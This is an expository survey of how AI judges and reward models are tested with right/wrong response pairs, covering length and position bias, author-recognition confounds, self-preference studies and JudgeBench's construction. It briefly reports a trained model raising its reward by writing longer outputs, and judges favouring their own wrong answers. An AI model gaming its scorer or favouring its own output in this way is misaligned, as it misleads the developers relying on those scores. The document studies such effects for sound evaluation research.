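# Testing AI judges with response pairs built from one model's samples, edits and rewrites

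## What a controlled test of a judge has to hold fixed

An AI judge is a language model that picks the better of two responses to a question, or grades a single response. A reward model gives each response to a question a numerical score, and the response with the higher score is judged better. Developers rely on both because human raters are slow and expensive, and because raters in a hurry make mistakes on hard questions, such as whether a proof holds or a program handles every input.

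Researchers test a judge by giving it pairs of responses where they already know which one is right, and counting how often it picks that one. If the right responses are also longer, better formatted, or written by a stronger model, the judge can score well without checking which response is right. There are several ways to build pairs that remove some of these differences, but none removes them all.

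### What judges are for

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a test set of this kind, lists three main uses for judges: ranking models against each other, supplying the reward when developers train a model, and choosing the best of N candidate answers once a model is in use (best-of-N sampling). By 2026 both evaluation and training routinely relied on judges, as *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes.

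In training, the model writes answers, the judge or reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. So the model also learns from the scorer's mistakes. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that a model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer outputs. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, response lengths stayed much more stable, and accuracy on a competition mathematics test was around 3% higher. Wrong reference answers can also lower accuracy. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a mathematics model entirely on incorrect reference answers, and its accuracy was 8–10% lower than that of the same model trained on clean data.

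A more accurate judge does not necessarily train a better model. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical, legal and financial tasks using rewards from a range of judges. They measured each judge's agreement with three frontier models and found that higher agreement did not reliably identify the best judge for training. Very weak judges could still do harm, and training with one of them left the smallest model performing well below where it had started.

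Theory and measurements both suggest that accuracy on pairs matters most directly when a judge selects answers, and somewhat less directly when it trains a model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N selection, yet can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward model stands in for human raters during training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicts best-of-N performance, but that RLHF performance also depends on whether the reward model and the model being trained come from the same base model.

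### Pairs, labels and confounds

A response pair is one question with two responses to it. An answer checker gives each response a correctness label, right or wrong, for example by comparing the final answer with a reference or running a program against unit tests. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the response labeled right.

Labels can be wrong. When Zhu and Kang rechecked a dataset of mathematics answers labelled incorrect, at least 16% turned out to be correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the reference listed only one. In other cases, the checker rejected an answer that matched the reference but was formatted differently. When a pair's label is wrong, a judge that picks the better response is marked wrong.

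The harder problem is confounds, which are differences other than correctness that go along with correctness in the test pairs. Suppose the correct response is the longer one in 80 of 100 pairs. A judge that always picks the longer response then scores 80% without assessing correctness. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example for reward models. If the negative reviews in a dataset also have more typos, comparing average rewards for positive and negative reviews will show a large "effect" of sentiment even for a reward model that ignores sentiment.

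The length of a response may sway a judge. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of news articles, and the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. When the researchers forced all summaries to a fixed share of the article's length, that fell to 57%. Some of the longer summaries may have been better, but without the length control nobody could tell whether the judges preferred them for their quality or their length.

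### The ideal contrast

Ideally, a tester would have two responses to a question x, y(1) and y(0), that are identical except that y(1) is correct and y(0) is not. The tester would show both to the judge and record the gap between their scores if the judge is a reward model, or which one it chooses if it compares responses. Any difference in the judge's reaction would then come from correctness. Reber and colleagues set up this contrast for any attribute of a response, such as sentiment or helpfulness, and average it over many questions to get what statisticians call a treatment effect.

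Nobody observes such a pair, because a response that a model has written is either right or wrong, and its counterpart does not exist. Medicine has the same problem. A patient either took the drug or didn't, and the outcome under the alternative is unknown.

Unlike a patient in a medical trial, a response can be copied and edited, so a tester can try to write a second version that differs only in correctness. But correctness is hard to change on its own. Suppose a response works out 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 = 408. Changing the 408 to 418 makes the answer wrong, but it also makes the response contradict itself, and a judge could catch that by checking the addition without doing the multiplication. Changing the 68 to 78 as well makes the addition work again, but now the error is in a different step and two numbers differ instead of one. In a long proof, keeping the steps consistent would take much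 larger changes.

So testers approximate, and they have four main ways of doing it.

- Cross-model pairs put a correct response from one model next to an incorrect response from another, which lets in differences of style and ability, and also self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing.
- Same-model pairs come from asking one model the same question many times and matching a correct answer with an incorrect one.
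- Planted errors start from a sound response, into which somebody deliberately inserts a mistake.
- Counterfactual rewrites have a language model rewrite a response so as to change one named attribute and nothing else.

### Why one model gives both right and wrong answers

One language model can supply both responses in a pair because it can respond differently to the same prompt. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every possible next token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A token's probability is proportional to exp(z/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature.

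Lowering the temperature makes the likeliest tokens even more likely, and raising it evens out the probabilities. If two tokens have a 70% and a 30% chance at temperature 1, the split is about 84 to 16 at temperature 0.5 and about 60 to 40 at temperature 2. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different draw early on, such as a different substitution in an integral, can lead to a different solution and final answer.

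Each question therefore has its own success probability for a given model and temperature. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured these probabilities for four models on coding, mathematics and theory-of-mind questions, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. Nearly all questions followed one of two patterns. Either the model always solves the question at temperature zero and does worse as the temperature rises, or it never solves it at zero, improves up to some best temperature, and then declines. Where the success probability is between zero and one, repeated sampling can produce both right and wrong answers to the same question. For some fairly easy questions, the answer at temperature zero is wrong, but a little randomness is enough to reach the right one.

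If a model solves a question with probability P, then k independent samples include both a right and a wrong answer with probability 1 − P^k − (1 − P)^k. With ten samples, that is 99.8% for P = 0.5 but only about 10% for P = 0.99. Repeated sampling therefore yields pairs mostly on questions the model answers inconsistently.

Judges are also language models, so their verdicts can vary between runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two small OpenAI judges 50 times on each of 29 pairs and found that on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same pair. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it. The pairs were deliberately close, and the order of the two responses varied between runs, so order rather than random sampling probably caused some of the inconsistency. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues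 (2026) repeated identical requests to fifteen judges and found that none changed more than 9% of its verdicts and several changed none.

### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Swapping the two responses reveals it, since the swap cannot change which one is better. When Zarei and colleagues forced judges to choose between summaries of equal length, the swap reversed between 24% and 53% of the choices, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came before them and the second when it came after.

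They interpret this as the judge falling back on position when it can't easily tell the responses apart by quality. Allowing an "equal" verdict and having the judge reason through each criterion first cut the disagreement by 44–65%, which is consistent with this interpretation but only indirect evidence for it.

Stronger judges have largely lost position bias on questions with a definite answer. Li, Miao and colleagues found that swapping the two responses in JudgeBench pairs changed 0.9% of verdicts for GPT-6 Astra and 28.3% for the older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini contradicted itself on 99 pairs, and on 83 of them it picked the first response both times. Current models still show the bias when the comparison is more a matter of degree. In *CodeHOI* (2026), which has judges compare computer-generated scenes of hands handling objects, reversing the order changed 11.7–20.0% of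 preferences for four frontier judges.

### Both-orders scoring and its chance levels

The simplest way to control for position bias is to put the correct response first half the time. A judge that always answers "A" then scores 50%, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out. An earlier version of that benchmark always put the correct response first, and most judges got a perfect consistency score that reflected only this order.

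Both-orders scoring is stricter. The tester shows every pair twice, swapping the positions the second time, and the judge earns credit only if it picks the correct response both times. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* because they consider a consistently wrong judge no more useful than an unstable one.

The rule changes what counts as chance, and how far depends on the way a judge behaves when it doesn't know.

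| Behaviour of a judge that knows nothing | Score per single showing | Both-orders score |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh in each order | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first position | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses once and sticks to that response | 50% | 50% |

The 25% is ½ × ½, the chance of guessing correctly in both showings. A judge that always picks the same position gets exactly one of the two right, so it scores zero. Real judges near chance can also score well below 25%. Two small open-weight models that Li, Miao and colleagues tested on JudgeBench scored 9.1% and 12.3%.

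Allowing ties changes the score a judge can get by guessing. Tan and colleagues also give credit for one correct verdict plus one tie, so a judge that guesses independently each time among "A", "B" and "tie" with equal probability scores 33% instead of 25%. Similarly, *mimeo* (2026), a study of AI agents built from experts' public writings, notes that 50% is not a valid baseline for a judge's order consistency when the judge can call ties.

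Tan and colleagues report a score of 50.86% for GPT-4o with a plain prompt and describe it as no better than random guessing. Under their scoring rule, that holds only for a judge that, when guessing, picks the same response in both orders. If a judge instead knows the answer on a share s of the pairs and guesses afresh in each order on the rest, its expected score is s + (1 − s)/4, so a score of 50.86% implies that s is about 34%. This is a calculation, not a published finding, and it depends heavily on the assumption about guessing. The same score implies that s is about 2% if the judge repeats its guesses across orders, and about 51% if it picks by position when it doesn't know the answer.

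If a judge's guesses favour neither the right nor the wrong response, it should be wrong in both orders about as often as it is right in both by luck. Subtracting the share of pairs it gets wrong in both orders from the share it gets right in both therefore estimates s under all three behaviours. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures of Li, Miao and colleagues give 52.3% right in both orders and 19.4% wrong in both, so the estimate of s is about 33%.

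Reward models need separate treatment because a reward model that scores each response on its own can't be biased by order, and one that picks at random still scores 50%. In Tan and colleagues' results, the best reward model and a judge built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet both reach 64.29%. The same arithmetic gives an s of about 29% for the reward model and about 52% for the judge, if the judge guesses independently in each order and never calls a tie.

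Swapping the order of the responses does not control for confounds such as length. A judge that always picks the longer response will pick the same one in both orders, so it gets full credit on every pair where the longer response is correct.

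## Pairs taken from different models

The simplest way to get a right and a wrong answer to the same question is to ask two models. The label on such a cross-model pair may come from an answer checker, people's votes for the response they prefer, or another model's grades. MT-Bench and RewardBench, two widely used test sets, contain many such pairs.

### How MT-Bench and RewardBench get their pairs

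*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses 80 manually written questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up that the model must also answer. Six models answered them, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained for conversation. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers and cast about 3,000 votes. The label is a human preference, and a judge's score is how often it agrees with the voters. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

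*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 test items for reward models, mostly from existing datasets. Each item has a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. Three of the subsets use responses from AlpacaEval, a leaderboard for chat models. For each of these, the researchers decided in advance which model's responses would be chosen and which model's would be rejected. In the easiest subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. The researchers read the pairs and threw out those where the chosen response was wrong.

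RewardBench also reuses MT-Bench responses, but labels them with GPT-4's grades instead of the human votes. The easy subset pairs responses graded 10 with responses graded 1, and the hard subset pairs grades of 7–8 with grades of 5–6. The researchers again checked the results by hand, and dropped about 10% of the responses. RewardBench's programming subsets are not cross-model, and pair working code with a buggy version that often differs by only one or two tokens.

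Cross-model pairs take little effort to build because the responses often exist already. They also make use of questions for which one model's samples are all correct or all incorrect. If one model always solves a question and another never does, sampling either one repeatedly never produces a pair with one correct and one incorrect response, but taking one response from each does.

Pairs taken from different models also resemble the comparisons judges make when they rank models. On Chatbot Arena, a website that Zheng and colleagues set up alongside MT-Bench, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. A judge that stands in for those voters will compare responses from two models with different styles. For developers who want a judge for a leaderboard, accuracy on cross-model pairs is close to what they need to know. It is a worse guide to how well a judge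 will work in best-of-N sampling or training, where the responses usually come from one model.

### Unequal strength makes errors easy to spot

When Tan and colleagues designed JudgeBench, they considered mixing responses from several models and decided against it. They worried that weaker models' errors would be too easy to spot, that judges would go by style instead of correctness, and that judges would favour their own responses.

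In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues measured GPT-4's agreement with human votes separately for each pair of models. Agreement was about 70% when the two models had similar win rates and nearly 100% when their win rates were far apart. The average therefore depends heavily on which models the tester includes. An 85% agreement rate on a mix of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B is weak evidence of how well the judge would do on two models of the same strength.

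In RewardBench the gaps are often huge. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 97.7% and Alpaca 7B had 26.5%. Lambert and colleagues also noticed that in the MT-Bench data, GPT-4 often gave its very low grades to gibberish or repetitive text, which a judge can reject without knowing anything about the question. Of the 20 best open models in their results, 18 scored above 90% on the Chat section, which contains the AlpacaEval pairs and the easier MT-Bench pairs. The same 20 models scored between 47% and 77% on the Chat Hard section. That section also includes trick questions written to fool judges, so more evenly matched responses don't explain the whole drop.

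### What a judge can score by recognising the author

Pairing models of unequal strength causes a second problem, even if every error is subtle. The stronger model wrote most of the right answers, so a judge can score well by recognizing which model wrote each response.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions independently, one with accuracy a = 0.8 and the other with accuracy b = 0.6. Both are right on 48 questions and both are wrong on 8, and neither group gives a usable pair. On 32 questions only the stronger model is right (0.8 × 0.4), and on 12 only the weaker one is (0.2 × 0.6). That leaves 44 pairs, and the stronger model wrote the correct response in 32 of them. In general its share is

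a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

which here is 32/44, or about 73%. A judge that recognises the stronger model's writing and always picks it scores 73% without reading the answers for correctness.

| Accuracy of stronger model | Accuracy of weaker model | Usable pairs per 100 questions | Score from recognising the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 48 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 46 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 44 | 73% |
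| 0.9 | 0.6 | 42 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 68 | 98% |

This cue doesn't help on same-model pairs, since both responses have the same author, so a judge relying on it scores 50%. On cross-model pairs, scoring in both orders removes neither the cue's effect nor a preference for length.

The cue also inflates the scores of judges that check some answers. If a judge can tell which response is right on 30% of pairs and picks the stronger model's response on the rest, then with models whose accuracies are 0.8 and 0.6 it scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.73, or about 81%. On same-model pairs it would score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5, or 65%, if it spotted errors there equally well.

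Assuming independence understates the strength of this cue, because real models tend to find the same questions hard. With accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6, the stronger model is the only one right on 20 more questions per 100 than the weaker model is, however much their successes overlap. If the weaker model alone is right on 4 questions instead of 12, the stronger model alone is right on 24, and a judge that recognises the author and always picks the stronger model scores 86% (24 of 28 pairs). If the weaker model never solves a question that the stronger one misses, that judge scores 100%.

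Because of how the pairs were built, knowing the source of each response is enough to tell which one is labeled as better in about a quarter of RewardBench. In all 290 AlpacaEval pairs, the chosen response comes from the stronger of two fixed models. In another 447 pairs, on mathematics, the chosen response is a reference solution and the rejected one comes from a fine-tuned GPT-4.

A tester with an answer checker can fix this part by keeping equal numbers of pairs in which each model is right. In the example, that means keeping 12 of each and discarding the other 20 of the 44 pairs. A judge that always picks the same author then scores 50%. Balancing doesn't change how obvious each model's mistakes are, and a judge that favours one author's style will still get pairs wrong because of it.

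### Each model has its own style

A judge can use this cue without identifying which model wrote a response. Responses from different models differ in length, layout, tone and how they open, and a judge that favours the stronger model's style will pick the same responses as one that recognises the model.

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations, which changed its style much more than its knowledge. Its average MT-Bench grade from GPT-4 rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They conclude that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style GPT-4 prefers. Some of the rise in its grade is probably deserved, since the original model had never been trained to hold a conversation, but very little of it can come from greater knowledge.

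RewardBench includes one attempt to control for style. For one AlpacaEval subset, Lambert and colleagues chose two models whose responses have almost the same average length, 1,790 and 1,774 characters. This removes length as a cue on average, though individual pairs can still differ in length, and it doesn't control for layout or tone.

Lambert and colleagues' results also suggest that some reward models rely on polish when scoring responses. Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on the Chat section, but only 31.3% on a set of 134 pairs in which the rejected response answers a closely related instruction instead of the one in the prompt. They describe the two responses in such pairs as similar in style with slightly different subjects. A score that far below chance suggests that the model favored some feature of the wrong responses. Because these pairs are adversarial and test instruction following,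 the result is better evidence of what the Chat score fails to test than of how the model would do on ordinary mistakes.

### Does the judge favour its own text?

Self-preference is the best-studied of the three confounds. It matters whenever the judge also wrote one of the responses, and it can raise or lower the judge's score. In the example above, a judge that always picks its own answer scores 73% if it is the model with accuracy 0.8 and 27% if it is the model with accuracy 0.6.

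The MT-Bench study was an early attempt to measure whether AI judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded they had too little data to say whether the bias existed.

More data would not have been enough, because a model that prefers its own answers may be right to. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, dealt with this by using questions with objective answers: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming tasks with unit tests (MBPP+). Eleven open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, each compared their own responses with those of the same seven opponents, in both orders. The researchers then looked at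 pairs where exactly one response was correct and computed two numbers for each judge:

- the legitimate share, which is how often the judge was right when it picked itself
- the harmful rate, which is how often it picked itself when it was wrong and the opponent was right.

The largest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-72B, had a legitimate share of about 97% and a harmful rate of 86% on MATH500. Its harmful rate on MMLU was 73%. Models that were better at a task generally had a higher legitimate share. On mathematics and MMLU, better models also had higher harmful rates, though they made fewer mistakes that they could misjudge.

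A high legitimate share is only weak reassurance, because a judge that always picks its own answer also gets one against weak opponents. If the judge's accuracy is 0.8 and the opponent's is 0.3, the author-recognition formula gives such a judge a share of 90%. The harmful rate is more informative. Qwen2.5-72B's rate of 86% means that when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it chose the opponent's at most 14% of the time.

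That still doesn't show that authorship is the reason. Suppose the judge worked out 17 × 24 as 418 and has to compare its response with one that gives the correct answer, 408. If it can't do the multiplication, it might pick 418 no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong response with another model's wrong response to the same question, while keeping the correct response the same. They subtract the probability that the judge votes for the other model's wrong response from the probability that it votes for its own, and count only the excess as self-preference.

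They reran four earlier studies this way, including that of Chen and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in all. For tasks without objective answers, other language models decided which response was worse. A few of the results:

| Judge and task | Average vote for its own worse response | Excess over another model's worse response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
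| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method measured, leaving an excess of 10.4%. The excess was still statistically significant in 51% of the experiments, each of which is one judge on one dataset. In 44% there was no excess or a negative one. About half of the findings therefore survive in a smaller form. The lay summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* misreports the 89.6% as the share of "reported instances" in which the signature of self-preference is absent.

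The reduction also varied widely between judges. On MATH500 the mean reduction was 98.8%, and seven of the eleven judges ended up with figures below zero. Qwen2.5-72B's figure was still over a third of its original value, though this is based on only 20 questions.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements from the other model that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got consistent results with more statistical noise. This makes it less likely that the original result arose because the other model's response contained a sillier mistake, or because the judge repeated its own mistake when it checked the answers and so found only its own response convincing. The judge could still prefer its own style of explanation without in any sense recognising itself, which would be just as much of a problem for someone testing judges with cross-model pairs.

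In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for pairs of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded every response from 0 to 10. Two responses counted as equal if their average grades were within 0.25 points of each other. Each model then compared its own responses with equally good ones from the others, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it picked its own response both times and subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs that other models had written.

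Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed little preference either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest positive gap, picking its own response in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest negative gap, picking its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%.

These figures call for some caution. The two graders differed by 0.54 points on average when they graded the same response, which is twice the gap that counts as equal. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, three human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels only 79.8% of the time.

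The baseline is the bigger problem. Subtracting it doesn't cancel general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Their formula includes each third-party pair twice, once with each response as the target, and a stable verdict counts for exactly one of the two. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. A judge that prefers bulleted lists and also writes them will still appear to favour itself. The near-zero score of Llama-3.2-3B means little for a related reason. By the same arithmetic, it gave a stable verdict on only about 1.4% of the baseline pairs, so there was almost no chance of detecting a preference for any model.

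### Where the self-preference studies disagree

The studies differ on how large the bias is. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, Chen and colleagues report 86%, while Roytburg and colleagues start from 54%, which the control reduces to 20 points. Part of the difference between the studies arises because one counts final verdicts and the other averages probabilities.

The two studies also disagree on whether Llama-3.1-8B favours its own responses. Yang and colleagues find that it favours other models on AlpacaEval prompts, while Roytburg and colleagues find a small excess in its own favour on the same kind of prompt. Both could be right, because one study uses pairs of roughly equal quality and the other uses pairs where the judge's response is worse. The style problem in the equal-quality baseline could also explain the difference.

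The two studies also disagree about whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that having the judge write a long chain of reasoning before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference. With the replacement control, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from step-by-step reasoning, and self-preference seemed to increase in Qwen models.

The replacement study has the most convincing design, because it changes the author while keeping the question and the correct response fixed. It supports the conclusion that some judges favour their own wrong answers, by up to about 20 points, but many don't. All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ for current judges. A tester can avoid the most direct form of the problem by never letting a model judge pairs that it helped write. A judge may still favour text that resembles its own,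 such as the output of a smaller model from the same developer.

### Why restyling the pairs afterwards doesn't repair them

If a language model rewrites both responses in one common style to remove style as a factor, any human preference label for the pair is no longer valid. The voters chose between the original texts, and they were voting partly on style, as Li and colleagues point out in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*.

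Say two responses to a question about inflation are both accurate, and a voter picks the first because it has a clear layout and the second is one long paragraph. After the rewrite, both have the same layout. The reason for the vote is gone, but the first response is still labeled as better, so a judge that prefers the second loses a point. The only way to find out which response the voter would have picked after the rewrite is to collect the votes again.

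Grades from a model have the same weakness, because the model also saw the original wording. In RewardBench's hard MT-Bench subset, Lambert and colleagues found that the pairs differed mostly in style, such as short against long answers, and they kept a label if there was some reason for it. Restyling those pairs could remove most of the differences that the labels reflect.

Rewriting can also fail to measure style bias when the two responses come from different models. A tester might polish the worse response and check whether the judge changes its verdict. Because the responses already differed in style, the polish may widen the gap in one pair and close it in another. The change in verdicts then mixes the effect of the rewrite with that of the original differences.

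Objective labels are more likely to stay valid after a rewrite. If the correct answer is 408 and the rewritten response still gives 408, it is still correct. But the stronger model still wrote most of the correct answers, and the weaker model's mistakes are as obvious as before. The rewrite may also change more than style. Zheng and colleagues found a controlled study of self-preference hard to run because they couldn't easily rephrase a response in another model's style without changing its quality.

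For these reasons, Li and colleagues don't restyle the pairs from RewardBench or MT-Bench. Of the existing test sets they use, they make new style and length variants only for JudgeBench, where one model wrote both responses and an answer checker supplied the label.

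## Repeated samples from one model

A tester can build response pairs from one model by asking it each question several times and keeping the questions it answers inconsistently. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench this way in 2024, and researchers were still comparing judges on it in the autumn of 2026. Because one model wrote both responses in every pair, a judge can't raise its score by recognising which response came from a stronger model.

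### Building the pairs

The procedure works for any set of questions that comes with an answer checker. Tan and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Choose hard questions with definite answers.
2. Have one strong model, GPT-4o, answer each question k times.
3. Label every response right or wrong with the answer checker.
4. Check the labels again with a second method, and discard any response on which the two disagree.
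5. Drop every question whose responses are all right or all wrong.
6. For the questions that are left, pair a right response with a wrong one.
7. Show each pair to the judge in both orders, and count inconsistent verdicts as wrong.

They never state k, but they mention 7,000 responses to 1,400 of the questions, which works out at five each.

The second check is needed because formatting errors can easily cause the first to mark a correct answer wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt asks the model to end by writing its chosen letter five times so that a program can extract it. In one response to a question about jaw muscles, the model chose the correct option, I, but wrote "IIIIi", and the program found no answer. If that response had been used as the wrong one in a pair, a judge could have been marked right for rejecting it over the typo, or marked wrong for recognizing that its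 anatomy was correct. The second checker, GPT-4o-mini, is given the correct answer and ignores the format. It marked the response correct, so the two checks disagreed and Tan and colleagues discarded the response. The checks agreed on 97.7% of the 7,000 responses, leaving about 160 to discard.

The 350 pairs come from three existing sets of questions:

| Category | Source | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro, college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options | 154 |
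| Reasoning | LiveBench, including logic puzzles | 98 |
| Mathematics | LiveBench, including competition problems | 56 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench, programming contest problems | 42 |

For the knowledge pairs, Tan and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects. GPT-4o gave at least one right and one wrong answer to 347 of these 1,400 questions, and the final set uses 11 from each subject.

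This is a small test. A score near 50% on 350 pairs has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and on the 42 coding pairs the margin is about 15. When Tan and colleagues tried a larger set of 770 knowledge pairs, the scores of six judges moved by up to 4.3 points, but their ranking stayed the same.

### Why the pairs should be hard

Tan and colleagues assume that if a model can't answer a question reliably, it will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Sampling until the model contradicts itself should therefore produce pairs that are hard to judge.

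This assumes that recognising a right answer takes roughly the same ability as producing one, which is clearly untrue for some questions. To solve x² − 5x = 14, a model has to factor the equation or apply a formula, but to check the answer x = 7 it only has to work out 49 − 35. The assumption is more plausible for the question about jaw muscles, where there is nothing to calculate and a model that doesn't know the anatomy can only guess.

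The premise also depends on wrong answers coming from a lack of ability rather than bad luck. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time and makes an arithmetic slip the rest of the time. A judge with the same abilities could solve the problem again and pick the response that agrees with its own answer. It would be right at least 90% of the time when shown the pair once. If it saw the two responses in both orders and solved the problem afresh each time, it would be right in both orders at least 81% of the time. On a problem that the model solves only 20% of the time, the same strategy could do worse than guessing, because the model may keep making the same mistake. JudgeBench can contain both kinds of problem because it requires only one right answer and one wrong one.

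On average the premise held for GPT-4o, whose accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the same questions. But the premise is only about a model judging its own responses, so it gives no reason to expect that a stronger judge will find GPT-4o's mistakes hard to spot. Tan and colleagues accept that the pairs may be unusually difficult for GPT-4o itself.

### Which questions survive

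A question survives only if its k samples include both a right and a wrong answer. For a generator with success rate p, the chance of that is, as before,

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate p | k = 5 | k = 8 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 57% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 23% | 34% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 8% | 28% |

The formula is symmetric, so a question the generator solves 5% of the time survives as often as one it solves 95% of the time.

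Only 347 of the 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, or 25%, passed this filter by having both a right and a wrong answer among GPT-4o's five samples. If GPT-4o had a 70% success rate on every question, about 83% would have passed. A question with a success rate between 20% and 80% has at least a 67% chance of passing, so such questions can have made up no more than about 37% of the 1,400. GPT-4o was therefore right more than 80% of the time or less than 20% of the time on most of the questions.

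JudgeBench therefore provides little evidence about how judges handle questions that its generator answers correctly in every sample or in none. For example, a high score doesn't show how a judge would handle a question on which every sample contains the same mistake, because such a question never yields a pair.

### Better generators leave fewer usable questions

If a generator answers 1,000 questions eight times each, with a success rate of 0.5 on every question, about 992 of the questions are usable. With a better model, that number falls to about 337 at a success rate of 0.95 and about 77 at 0.99. Tan and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a second version of the test, and it already left only 233 of the 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions usable, compared with 347 for GPT-4o.

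Drawing more samples recovers some of the lost questions, but it makes mislabelled answers a bigger problem. Suppose an answer checker catches every wrong answer but also rejects one right answer in 200. When the generator is right half the time, only about 0.5% of the responses labelled wrong are right. When it is right 99% of the time, mistakes are so rare that about a third of the responses labelled wrong are right. A judge that assessed every answer correctly would then lose points on about a third of the pairs. JudgeBench's second check therefore matters more as the generator improves.

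Keeping the old pairs doesn't solve the problem either, because they contain GPT-4o's mistakes from 2024 on questions that newer judges may solve easily. A judge that can solve the question only has to compare final answers and doesn't need to find the error in the wrong response. As judges improve, scores bunch near the top, and the few remaining misses may reflect bad labels as much as bad judging.

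So as models improve, the test needs new pairs made with harder questions and a newer generator. LiveBench makes this easier because it releases new questions every month, which also reduces the chance that a judge saw the questions and answers in training.

### The original results

The first published scores are now mostly of historical interest. All the judges below evaluated each pair in both orders, while the reward model scored each response separately.

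| Judge or reward model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.2% | 48.0% | 66.1% | 61.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, fuller prompt | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fuller prompt | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini (low), fuller prompt | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| o3-mini (high), fuller prompt | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |
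| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 83.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |

The plain prompt asks only which response is better and forbids explanation. The fuller prompt tells the judge to answer the question itself first, then compare both responses with its own answer and correct their mistakes. With the fuller prompt, GPT-4o judged 20 more of the 350 pairs correctly.

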